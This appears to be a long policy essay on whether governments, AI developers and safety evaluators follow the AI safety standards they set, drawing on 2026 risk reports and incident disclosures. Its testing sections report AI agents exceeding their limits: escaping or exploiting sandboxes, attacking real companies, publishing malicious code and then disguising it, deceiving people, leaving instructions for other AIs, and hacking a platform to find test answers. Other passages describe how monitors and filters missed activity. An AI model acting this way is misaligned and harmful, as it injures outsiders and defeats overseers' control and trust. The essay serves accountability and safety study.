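A central register does not by itself ensure that departments disclose their AI systems. The United Kingdom had a compulsory register before Australia did, but many departments failed to list their AI systems on it in 2024. Switzer's *Not all government agencies are being honest about how they use AI* (2025), a reprint of the Australian researchers' early article, describes a slight improvement in 2025, but many high-risk systems that British campaign groups had identified were still missing. The groups could spot these gaps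 only because they had found the systems another way. Without a second source, people cannot tell what is missing from a register that relies on departments to report their own systems.

### South Africa's invented references

South Africa published a draft national AI policy for public comment on 10 April 2026. The news outlet News24 then discovered that some of the academic journals cited in the draft did not exist (ITWeb, 2026). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), at least 10% of the draft's academic references were fictitious. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April.

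The minister said the most plausible explanation was that his department had included AI-generated citations in the draft policy "without proper verification", according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) from SAnews, the government's news service. He promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and checking the text. In June the Cabinet approved the withdrawal so that officials could rework the policy and, among other things, set national standards for the ethical use of AI, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026).

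The department failed a fairly basic version of the compliance test because it used AI carelessly while telling the country how to use AI well. Nothing suggests that it meant to deceive anyone, and the rule was clear, since every student knows that a cited source has to exist. Incapacity is the best explanation, meaning that either nobody was responsible for looking up the references or somebody was and didn't do it.

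Any claim that rested on an invented article now has no support, but the false references don't show that the policy's proposals are wrong. Withdrawing the whole draft was reasonable because the department could no longer vouch for the references nobody had checked.

Malatsi said the lapse "proves why vigilant human oversight" of AI is critical. It also shows how little a bare requirement for human oversight can achieve, since officials had drafted and reviewed the document and the Cabinet had approved it for publication. In September, Malatsi said his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback to the department from the first draft (Schutters 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). A plainer admission followed a few days later and became the title of Whitehead (2026), *We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography*. The reviewers seem to have read the arguments closely but ignored the sources.

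This draft would have complied with a rule that required only that "a human must review AI-generated material." A more robust rule would name the person who has to open each cited source and record that it exists and supports the claim. That work is tedious, and a department that tried it on its own documents would learn how many hours it takes. Malatsi's department could do so with the new draft he has promised by March 2027.

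## Do AI companies apply their safety policies to their own use of AI?

An AI company is usually the first user of its own models. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Staff also tend to use models with fewer safeguards than customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which developers keep for research. An internal model may also read private code, start training runs and direct other models.

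A company has a good reason to treat its own use of AI more loosely, because it knows who its employees are. But part of their work is building the next model, so an unnoticed fault in that work could carry over into everything the company later sells.

A developer that publishes a safety framework tells the public that powerful models need tests, filters and monitoring. It passes the compliance test if the same protections, or equally effective ones, apply to its own staff and contractors.

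### What the law covers

Kwon and Casper looked at the main AI rules that American and European lawmakers passed or proposed in 2025 and found three gaps in how those rules treat companies' internal use of AI.

The scope of the rules is often unclear. A law may impose duties on "deployment", or exempt research, without explaining when research becomes ordinary use. Routinely using a model to write code for its successor is arguably both.

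The rules also rely on assessments at fixed moments, typically a release. But engineers can retrain an internal model or connect it to a new tool at any time, without giving it a new version number.

Finally, regulators lack information about internal models. When a public model misbehaves, users complain and journalists write about it, but an internal model draws no such complaints or coverage, so officials may not know enough to ask the right questions. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit their trial protocols before testing begins.

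The table compares two state laws with the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice, which sets out how companies that sign it can meet the act's duties on general-purpose models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Explicitly included, but "extensively", a key term, has no definition | The same | Probably included when a company puts a system into service for its "own use" |
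| Regular paperwork | A confidential summary of risks from internal use every quarter | The same | A general safety framework, with a detailed report on a model only when it goes on the market |
| Changes between reports | No definition of a change that needs a new disclosure | The same | A new assessment after a "material" change, as the company judges it |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Duty to report throughout the model's life |

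The two state laws cover internal use fairly well because they mention it explicitly. The word "extensively" could still be ambiguous, since a company might have fifty engineers using a model or one engineer running fifty copies of it overnight.

The bigger weakness is the lack of independent verification, for which Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law. The state gets a summary of the risks without the test results behind it. California protects some employees who report problems, while New York does not. New York requires developers to register, but the register lists companies, not the models they use internally. A proposed federal law would go further by letting officials demand code and model weights, but its penalties would apply only once a company released a system to outsiders.

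There is a dispute about whether the EU's AI Act covers internal models at all. Kwon and Casper think it generally does, because the act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. A general-purpose model comes under the act when the company builds it into such a system. The main exception is narrow and applies to systems that exist solely for scientific research.

The opposing argument is based on recital 97 in the act's explanatory preamble. Under that recital, the duties on models should not apply if a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Elon Musk has written that Grok, the model made by his company xAI, will read every post on his social network to choose what users see. This use is internal but essential to a service, so the duties would apply under either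 reading. A coding agent that helps train the next model does not serve customers yet, so the duties might not apply to it under the second reading, although this is the kind of internal use that worries safety researchers most.

The state laws largely hold developers to the frameworks they publish, so a company can also limit a law's reach by how it writes its framework. Anthropic has two such documents, a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a "frontier compliance framework" that supplements it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complained that the compliance framework was weaker and had no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

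It is reasonable to want flexibility when models change every few months, but every regulated company wants it. Anthropic may fear a penalty for an honest mistake. If so, a trial run should reveal this, and legislators would benefit from knowing which internal duties the company is willing to carry out but doesn't want to commit to.

In April 2026, researchers proposed a common standard for reports on internal use that would satisfy all three regimes. A developer would write a report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which deals with the problem of fixed assessment dates. The report would cover two threats: an AI that misbehaves on its own and an insider who misuses one. For each, the developer would examine means, motive and opportunity, and argue that the model was safe to use.

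That template is sensible because it would make different companies' reports easier to compare and missing answers easier to notice. But it can't ensure that a company considers every route, and Anthropic overlooked a large one.

### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers events up to 15 July. Most press coverage focused on its rating for misalignment, the risk that models act against their developers' intentions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that a less noticed failure was more serious.

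Developers pay people to converse with a model and judge its answers, then use those judgments in training. Anthropic did this through outside vendors, on what it calls human feedback platforms. In May 2025 it began releasing models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic through the feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The great majority of them could hold open-ended conversations with the model.

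The cause was a single software setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the conversations never reached the people or programs that normally review them. Anyone looking for a dangerous exchange would have had to go back to the raw transcripts.

The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that many vendors' checks could not have kept out people seeking help with a weapon. It thinks such a person could probably have got a job at one of those vendors, for example as a red-teamer, testing models by trying to make them misbehave so that the developer can fix the problems.

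Once it knew about the gap, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had typed and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure.
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming.
- 62 came from neither.

Staff read all 62, along with a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have both good and bad uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

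That conclusion is plausible, but the review was least thorough for red-teamers, the group in which an attacker could hide most easily. Red-teamers ask for dangerous information as part of their job, so a malicious one would look much like the others, and staff read only 30 of the group's 378 flagged transcripts. If five of those 378 had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three. The review also relied on Sonnet 5 to recognise carefully disguised requests.

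Anthropic wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. In April 2026 an outsider told the company about another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that let them use models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had taken model weights or customer data.

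Anthropic had published its first risk report in February 2026, while the filters were still off. That report rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons of known types as "very low" and did not consider the feedback platforms. Anthropic now rates the risk at that time as "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". The change is fairly quiet, since it appears deep in a very long document, but companies rarely publicly correct their own safety ratings.

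Anthropic failed the compliance test because it presented the filters as a necessary protection and then left them off for 50,000 people. Incapacity explains the failure better than insincerity does. The February report was evidently written by people who did not know what the flag did. Keeping the filters on would also have required little of the company, and it published the failure itself.

The framework may also have been flawed. A rule requiring a developer to have good classifiers is easier to satisfy than one requiring it to list all the traffic that bypasses them. The second rule would be more robust, particularly if it also required separate switches for blocking and logging, so that the company would still have a record of whatever its filters missed.

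### A model that will never be released

The August report also revealed Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff use it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks.

Testing before release would miss such a model, but Anthropic also reviews models before it puts them into internal use. It began with limited use of Model 2 in parts of the company with better controls. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz was very happy to see this, but noted that the review was much shorter than the one before a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among senior people. Most or all of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model. According to The Next Web, Model 2 has still not been through Anthropic's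 full set of pre-release tests.

A company can fairly reply that it learns some things about a model only by using it, so a small, controlled start is sensible. Saving the longer review for public release is harder to justify. Anthropic argues in its own risk assessment that catastrophic harm from misaligned models in outside use is "unlikely compared with internal usage". If internal use is the greater danger, the main review should come before a model spreads through the company, even if that delays the engineers.

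Once a model is in use, much of the protection comes from monitoring. An automated system examines what internal models write and do, reading some of the traffic in full and sampling the rest. A second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two instances it also removed most of the genuine alarms. Without it, researchers could have more than 9,000 cases a week to read, which isn't realistic. A METR researcher who tested the system from inside the company also found weaknesses, though METR (2026) judged that current models would find it very hard to exploit them.

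Better filtering would not help with agents that the system doesn't monitor. Among the failures in the August report, Mowshowitz lists "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". As on the feedback platforms, a safeguard existed but did not cover everything it should have. An auditor who measured only how well the classifiers and monitors worked on the traffic they received could have missed both gaps. To find them, the auditor would need a list of every place where a model runs, the same list that regulators lack.

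### Moving thresholds

Anthropic changed two of the thresholds in its safety framework before the August report.

One threshold concerns new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model reached it if it could "significantly help" someone trying to make them. Now the model has to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic judges that its models do not meet the new threshold. But it accepts that they may give significant help to relevant attackers, so on a plain reading they may well have met the old one.

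Mowshowitz thinks the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario but worries that it ignores other ways a model could help. More generally, he argues that thresholds were originally meant to commit a company in advance to a certain response if a certain thing happened. He now expects that if a model crosses a line in a way that seems harmless, Anthropic or another leading developer will move the line or find another way around it. He wants it to be much harder to change the rules, especially when a model is about to reach a threshold, but he doesn't want rules that can never be relaxed, because companies would then write only lax ones.

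That seems right, and most companies would expect the same of a regulator. Fuller's complaint about rules that change too often applies to a private rule-maker as much as to a king. A developer could address this complaint by keeping the old threshold for existing models and applying the new wording only to later ones.

The other changed threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic treats it as an early warning if progress becomes twice as fast as it was before AI began to help. In August the company judged that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it was less sure of this than before. Its clearest tests were no longer informative because the models did too well on them.

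In one newer test, models try to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview could handle reliably. Mythos 5, the company's strongest released model at the time, scored 50.3%, and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model would need to score about 85% to replace its research staff entirely. Replacing the staff is much harder than doubling their speed, so a score well below 85% doesn't show that the company is below the early-warning threshold.

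Anthropic plans to have several protections ready by the time it crosses this threshold, including ambitious security projects and a central log of all critical AI development that other AI systems would search for threats. Mowshowitz thinks the company is not close to having them all, so crossing the threshold would oblige it to do a lot of unfinished work. Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold, by estimating how fast its research would have gone without AI. An equal-assumptions test would not leave that judgment to the company alone.

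### What METR made of the evidence

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers took a different view of the research threshold. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning line. Both judgments can be true because an early warning is meant to come before the danger. But a company that misses the warning loses the time it was meant to provide.

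METR (2026) had already published a review of the same part of Anthropic's February report in May, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then prepared an updated review, expecting Anthropic to revise the public text. Outside review can therefore improve a company's reasoning, although the May review came about three months after the report.

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after its models broke into real systems during security tests, though it said its own arguments probably still supported "very low". In a separate METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with "low" as a best guess, mainly because they judged that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's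 safeguards or on its training of the models to behave well.

They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Their agreement that the risk is low is therefore much less reassuring than it sounds. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it will rise as they improve, unless the safeguards improve too. The low rating is also weak evidence that Anthropic's safety policy works, because a careless company with equally limited models might have deserved the same rating.

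Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, in October Anthropic gave six METR staff the employee-like access that Amodei had promised, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

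A company can give up its veto over an evaluator's conclusions and still redact the evidence behind them. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw a great deal of private data and could freely publish its broad conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

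Anthropic's reason is serious for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could show rivals how to do it. The exemption also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets. Whether it is principled depends on whether Anthropic would accept a report from OpenAI with the same material missing. Readers now have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement because METR doesn't sell the models, though it depends on developers for access.

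Anthropic also had an instance of Mythos 5, one of its Claude models, review its August assessment for 24 minutes, with access to internal documents, code and some of the staff's messages. Mythos 5 first pointed out its own conflict of interest and called the section candid and largely faithful. It then objected that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and that a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. Anthropic had also redacted an entire incident that Mythos 5 considered among the most informative about the models' behaviour, and Mythos 5 argued that the company could have published an abstract version.

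A model's approval of a report on its own safety would be very weak evidence, for the reason Lewis gave about methods that recommend themselves. Criticism is more informative because it is harder to explain as self-interest. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but it did not publish the incident. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of these reports but had not done so.

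### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

Critics accuse OpenAI of reinterpreting a threshold rather than rewriting one, as Anthropic did. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first model the company treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Early versions of the model had helped OpenAI's engineers debug its training.

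The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged within days that OpenAI had broken the framework. The group interpreted the framework as requiring any model rated "high" in cybersecurity to have safeguards against its own misconduct, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and said OpenAI had released the model without them. It argued that this also broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

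OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense as safety policy, since a model that hacks well but can't pursue a plan for long is less dangerous than one that can do both. But OpenAI wrote the framework, and courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, because that party could have made it clear. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change, so OpenAI could easily have added the condition about autonomy before the release.

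Legislators can learn from the dispute that a law requiring companies to follow their own frameworks is only as strict as those frameworks, which companies have a reason to write loosely. If a regulator accepts an interpretation that a company announces only when its model is ready, the framework hardly constrains the company. Anthropic's change to its weapons threshold was better in one respect, because outsiders could compare the old wording with the new.

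In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. OpenAI responded in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

### The company that reports most looks worst

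Anthropic itself published much of the evidence against it. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Given this difference in disclosure, Anthropic might be the most careful of the leading developers even though it has the most known failures.

Suppose two companies each had ten serious lapses last year. One searched hard, found eight and published six. The other hardly searched, found two and published neither. The first company gets bad press for six lapses, while the second appears to have had none and has no reason to search harder.

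Disclosure also invites further demands. After Anthropic described how its models had broken into outside systems, Rep. Greg Casar wrote to the company, then sent a second letter listing the questions it had not fully answered. In that letter, his office asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones. Congress should ask such questions, but a company can avoid them by not looking for incidents, and one that has looked carefully will usually have to say it can't be sure it found them all.

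Anthropic has continued to publish reports of unintended actions by its models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around restrictions on data. Some cases involved US government agencies' websites, and Anthropic notified the agencies. It said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. Reporting laws that focus on deaths, injuries and very large losses would probably not have required it to disclose most of them.

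This candour has limits, because Anthropic chooses what to publish and how to describe it. It also stands to gain from a reputation for honesty, particularly while it is asking governments to regulate its competitors. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the risk reports but changed his mind because they contained alarming information that the company did not have to reveal. He added the condition that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst of it, which readers cannot check themselves.

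Requiring every developer to report failures would reduce the penalty for being honest, provided that somebody checked which developers were looking for them. The quarterly summaries required by California and New York partly meet this need, but they are confidential, so they may help only officials to compare companies. The summaries would also need to contain comparable claims. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers do not currently make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could clearly verify or refute. Each report should at least state how much of the company's AI use it examined, how it searched for problems, how long each problem lasted and whether an insider or an outsider found it. A company that reported no failures after examining 2% of its traffic would then look less impressive than one that reported six after examining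 all of it.

For now, the fairest comparisons come from outsiders who examine several companies in the same way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four volunteered, and none made redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions that METR noted. Google DeepMind had already extended its safety framework in 2025 to large-scale internal use of models that might automate AI research. That is better than a policy that begins at release, but it doesn't show whether the company's staff followed it.

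xAI was not among the four. According to Mowshowitz, Musk has said that it has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. Making everyone responsible may encourage engineers to care about safety, but somebody still has to know which flag turns off the filters. There is much less public evidence about how xAI uses its own models, so a ranking by published failures would place it well ahead of Anthropic.

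## Do safety testers meet the standards they set for AI developers?

Evaluators expect a developer to contain a dangerous model, monitor it, and reassess its risks as it becomes more capable. In the summer of 2026, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in their security tests had attacked outsiders. Each had neglected at least one of these precautions.

### AISI leaves the connection open

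AISI's July exercise compared two simulated networks. AISI ran the security challenge 122 times with seven models, and most runs went as intended. But in ten runs between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

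In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Agents also sent deceptive messages to real people and left instructions where they expected other AI systems to read and obey them. One agent publicly offered to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

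No agent escaped the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents ran. The sandbox was meant to separate them from AISI's other systems, and it did. But AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. AISI had protected itself much better than it had protected strangers. Madison would have expected this, since the strangers bore most of the risk.

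On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It relied on the project's maintainer to reject the code, and it concedes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

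AISI's sandboxing guidelines recommend tailoring the sandbox to the design of each evaluation. That rule is so general that it is hard to break, because a tester could argue that an open connection suits a hacking test. AISI's practice is more informative, because it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. The tests in which agents were trying to hack something therefore had the loosest controls.

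AISI admits that it was slow to reconsider this risk as models improved. Capability thresholds are supposed to keep developers from making this mistake, but AISI seems to have had no such threshold for its own test settings.

The instructions were also poor. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task, and AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. These flaws are only part of the explanation, since some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

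AISI investigated both its own security and the model's behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it thinks it is in a simulation, although dismissing it would be convenient for both testers and developers.

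### Anthropic's tests were online by mistake

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, Anthropic began searching its old security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
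- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's infrastructure.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it realised that the target was real.

Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access. But Irregular, an outside partner, supplied the test environments, and they were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had noticed. The runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was plenty of time for live monitoring to catch the problem. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed either.

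Anthropic said that both companies could have checked the connection and read the logs more thoroughly, but that it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its alone. That is a good attitude for fixing things, but it doesn't settle who should have checked the connection. When two organisations share a test, each can easily assume that the other has checked, so a testing rule should name one of them to do it.

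The search also missed another group of tests that had been online, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found them in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude read the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. They contained no further incidents as serious as the four already known.

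This is fairly reassuring, although a model was again checking the work of models related to it. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents favored its own product. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the test set-up was more to blame than the model. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Explanations published quickly can contain such mistakes, so anyone who sets a short reporting deadline should expect corrections.

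### OpenAI's agents break out

OpenAI had tried to keep its tests offline. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that agents could reach only an internal service for installing software. They exploited flaws in that service to get onto the internet and leave messages for one another. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. In a forensic analysis cited by The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

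An agent first got online on 26 May, during the training of new research models, and an internal team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity within days. But the leaders who dealt with an outage of the same service in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the security tests, and by 8 July agents were online again. It discovered the wider activity only after a security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in. As at the CDC in 2014, what some staff knew had not reached the people who needed to act.

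The test itself made matters worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their improvised message board. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking because they wrongly thought the grader would also check how they had found it.

The three failures call for different remedies.

| | AISI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
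|---|---|---|---|
| How agents got online | Deliberate access | Misconfiguration | Escape through software flaws |
| What the testers believed | The risk was acceptable | The test was offline | The test was offline |
| What exposed the problem | General security monitoring, three days after the behaviour began | A search of old transcripts, months after the earliest incident | A security alert, almost eight weeks after an agent first got online |
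| What might have prevented it | A fresh risk assessment for more capable models | A check of the connection before each test | Stronger isolation, and a proper response to the first escape |

### Who adopted the repairs?

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access, which used to be the default in its hacking tests. It is adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that agents can solve a task by the intended route. In October, AISI (2026) stated the principle more strongly, saying that a test environment must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". It has also been checking for older incidents, and had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts by the time it disclosed the July incident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

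OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some training. It is building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and spending much more on monitoring models' reasoning.

Anthropic went further and set rules for other testers. It paused outside security tests of its unreleased models, and by the end of August it had resumed them under new conditions, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out. They apply to every organisation that tests an unreleased Claude model with reduced hacking safeguards:

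- Tests run offline by default, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation.
- The tester first has the model try to escape from the sandbox, under close human supervision.
- Someone confirms that the challenge has a solution.
- The prompt says what is out of bounds, as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") and not as a claim about the set-up.
- A live monitor that knows the limits ends any run that crosses them and alerts a person.

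Anthropic says it follows these proposed practices internally too. When it searched recent internal tests, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

AISI and Anthropic arrived at very similar lists after different failures, which is a good sign, but the lists are not yet a common standard. AISI's changes apply only to itself, while Anthropic's conditions apply to organisations that want access to its models. A tester that works only with another developer may not have agreed to either list. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about safe testing, which suggests it doesn't consider the matter settled.

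It would also be better if someone other than the developer enforced these conditions. A company that can suspend careless testers could also suspend careful ones whose conclusions it dislikes. That is an awkward power for a developer to hold over the people who assess it, though nothing suggests that Anthropic has used it this way.

### METR's own security

METR examines how well companies monitor their AI agents, and its own monitoring has failed too. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents involving outside attackers. In one, in March, an attacker stole an API key from a server that a METR researcher had set up, and used about $600,000 of credits on public models over three weeks. METR was so used to heavy usage and odd error messages that it did not recognise the theft.

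In May, while hackers were probing its systems, METR accidentally exposed a route to unpublished test data. Some of that data came from sensitive models and should not have been in the database. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR believes the attackers never reached the data. It has since hired a security lead and expanded its monitoring.

These lapses resemble those METR looks for in developers, which is embarrassing but doesn't make its criticisms of developers wrong. METR voluntarily published the lapses and explained why it had missed the theft. It also reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders during its evaluations. Anthropic's experience with initial scans is a reason to wait for the fuller account METR has promised.

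### Independence and the right to publish

The stolen credits had been a gift from the company whose models they paid for. METR says that donations fund its work and that AI companies give it access to models and free usage. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR can plausibly meet the financial criteria. Operational independence is much harder because outsiders cannot test an unreleased model without the company's consent, which the company can withdraw after a harsh report. A legal right of access would solve more of this problem than any conflict-of-interest policy.

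The field is also small. AISI said it intended to have METR review the July incident, and METR lists AISI as a partner. METR may well do an excellent job, and few other organisations could do the review. But this arrangement is close to Hurwicz's circle of guards, and it needs someone outside the circle who would gain from exposing a poor review.

Publication terms have improved quickly. Anthropic never used the veto it held over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. Even an unused veto weakens a review, though, because reviewers know about it while they write and the public may never hear of a review that a company blocked. METR was right to state the terms at the top, and it expected later work to have different terms.

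In mid-October, METR published a new approach to disclosure that allows it to tell readers whether a company has redacted anything and whether the findings depend significantly on what is missing. This allowed METR to disclose Anthropic's heavy redactions in November, so readers at least know how much of the argument they are taking on trust.

Access has also grown. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic gave METR's team employee-like access, company hardware and a place to work. This should make the team's work better informed, but it may also make them more sympathetic to the Anthropic employees they work beside, which is a familiar worry about bank examiners. METR might want to rotate its staff to reduce that risk.

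After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour, but on narrower terms. It confined them largely to one week of activity and a fixed set of questions. They could not query the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using. They had so much material to read that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident. OpenAI did invite them back twice when the first data proved inadequate.

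Anthropic's agreement with METR over its own four incidents is broader. It runs for eight weeks, with a possible extension, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. In both cases, however, the company under investigation agreed to the scope in advance, whereas aviation accident investigators do not negotiate with the airline over which days to examine.

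Evaluators have sometimes not disclosed who funded them. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems for testing AI. Epoch first disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the work on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced a record score on the problems. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted it should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors.

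OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, and no evidence emerged that it broke that promise. But the promise was verbal, so outsiders could do little to check it. Epoch has since published what OpenAI owns and can see, and it withholds some of the solutions so it can check for unfair scores. The episode is still a good reason to ask any evaluator who paid for a test, who has seen the answers, and what the contract forbids it to say.

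### Do the incidents discredit compulsory testing?

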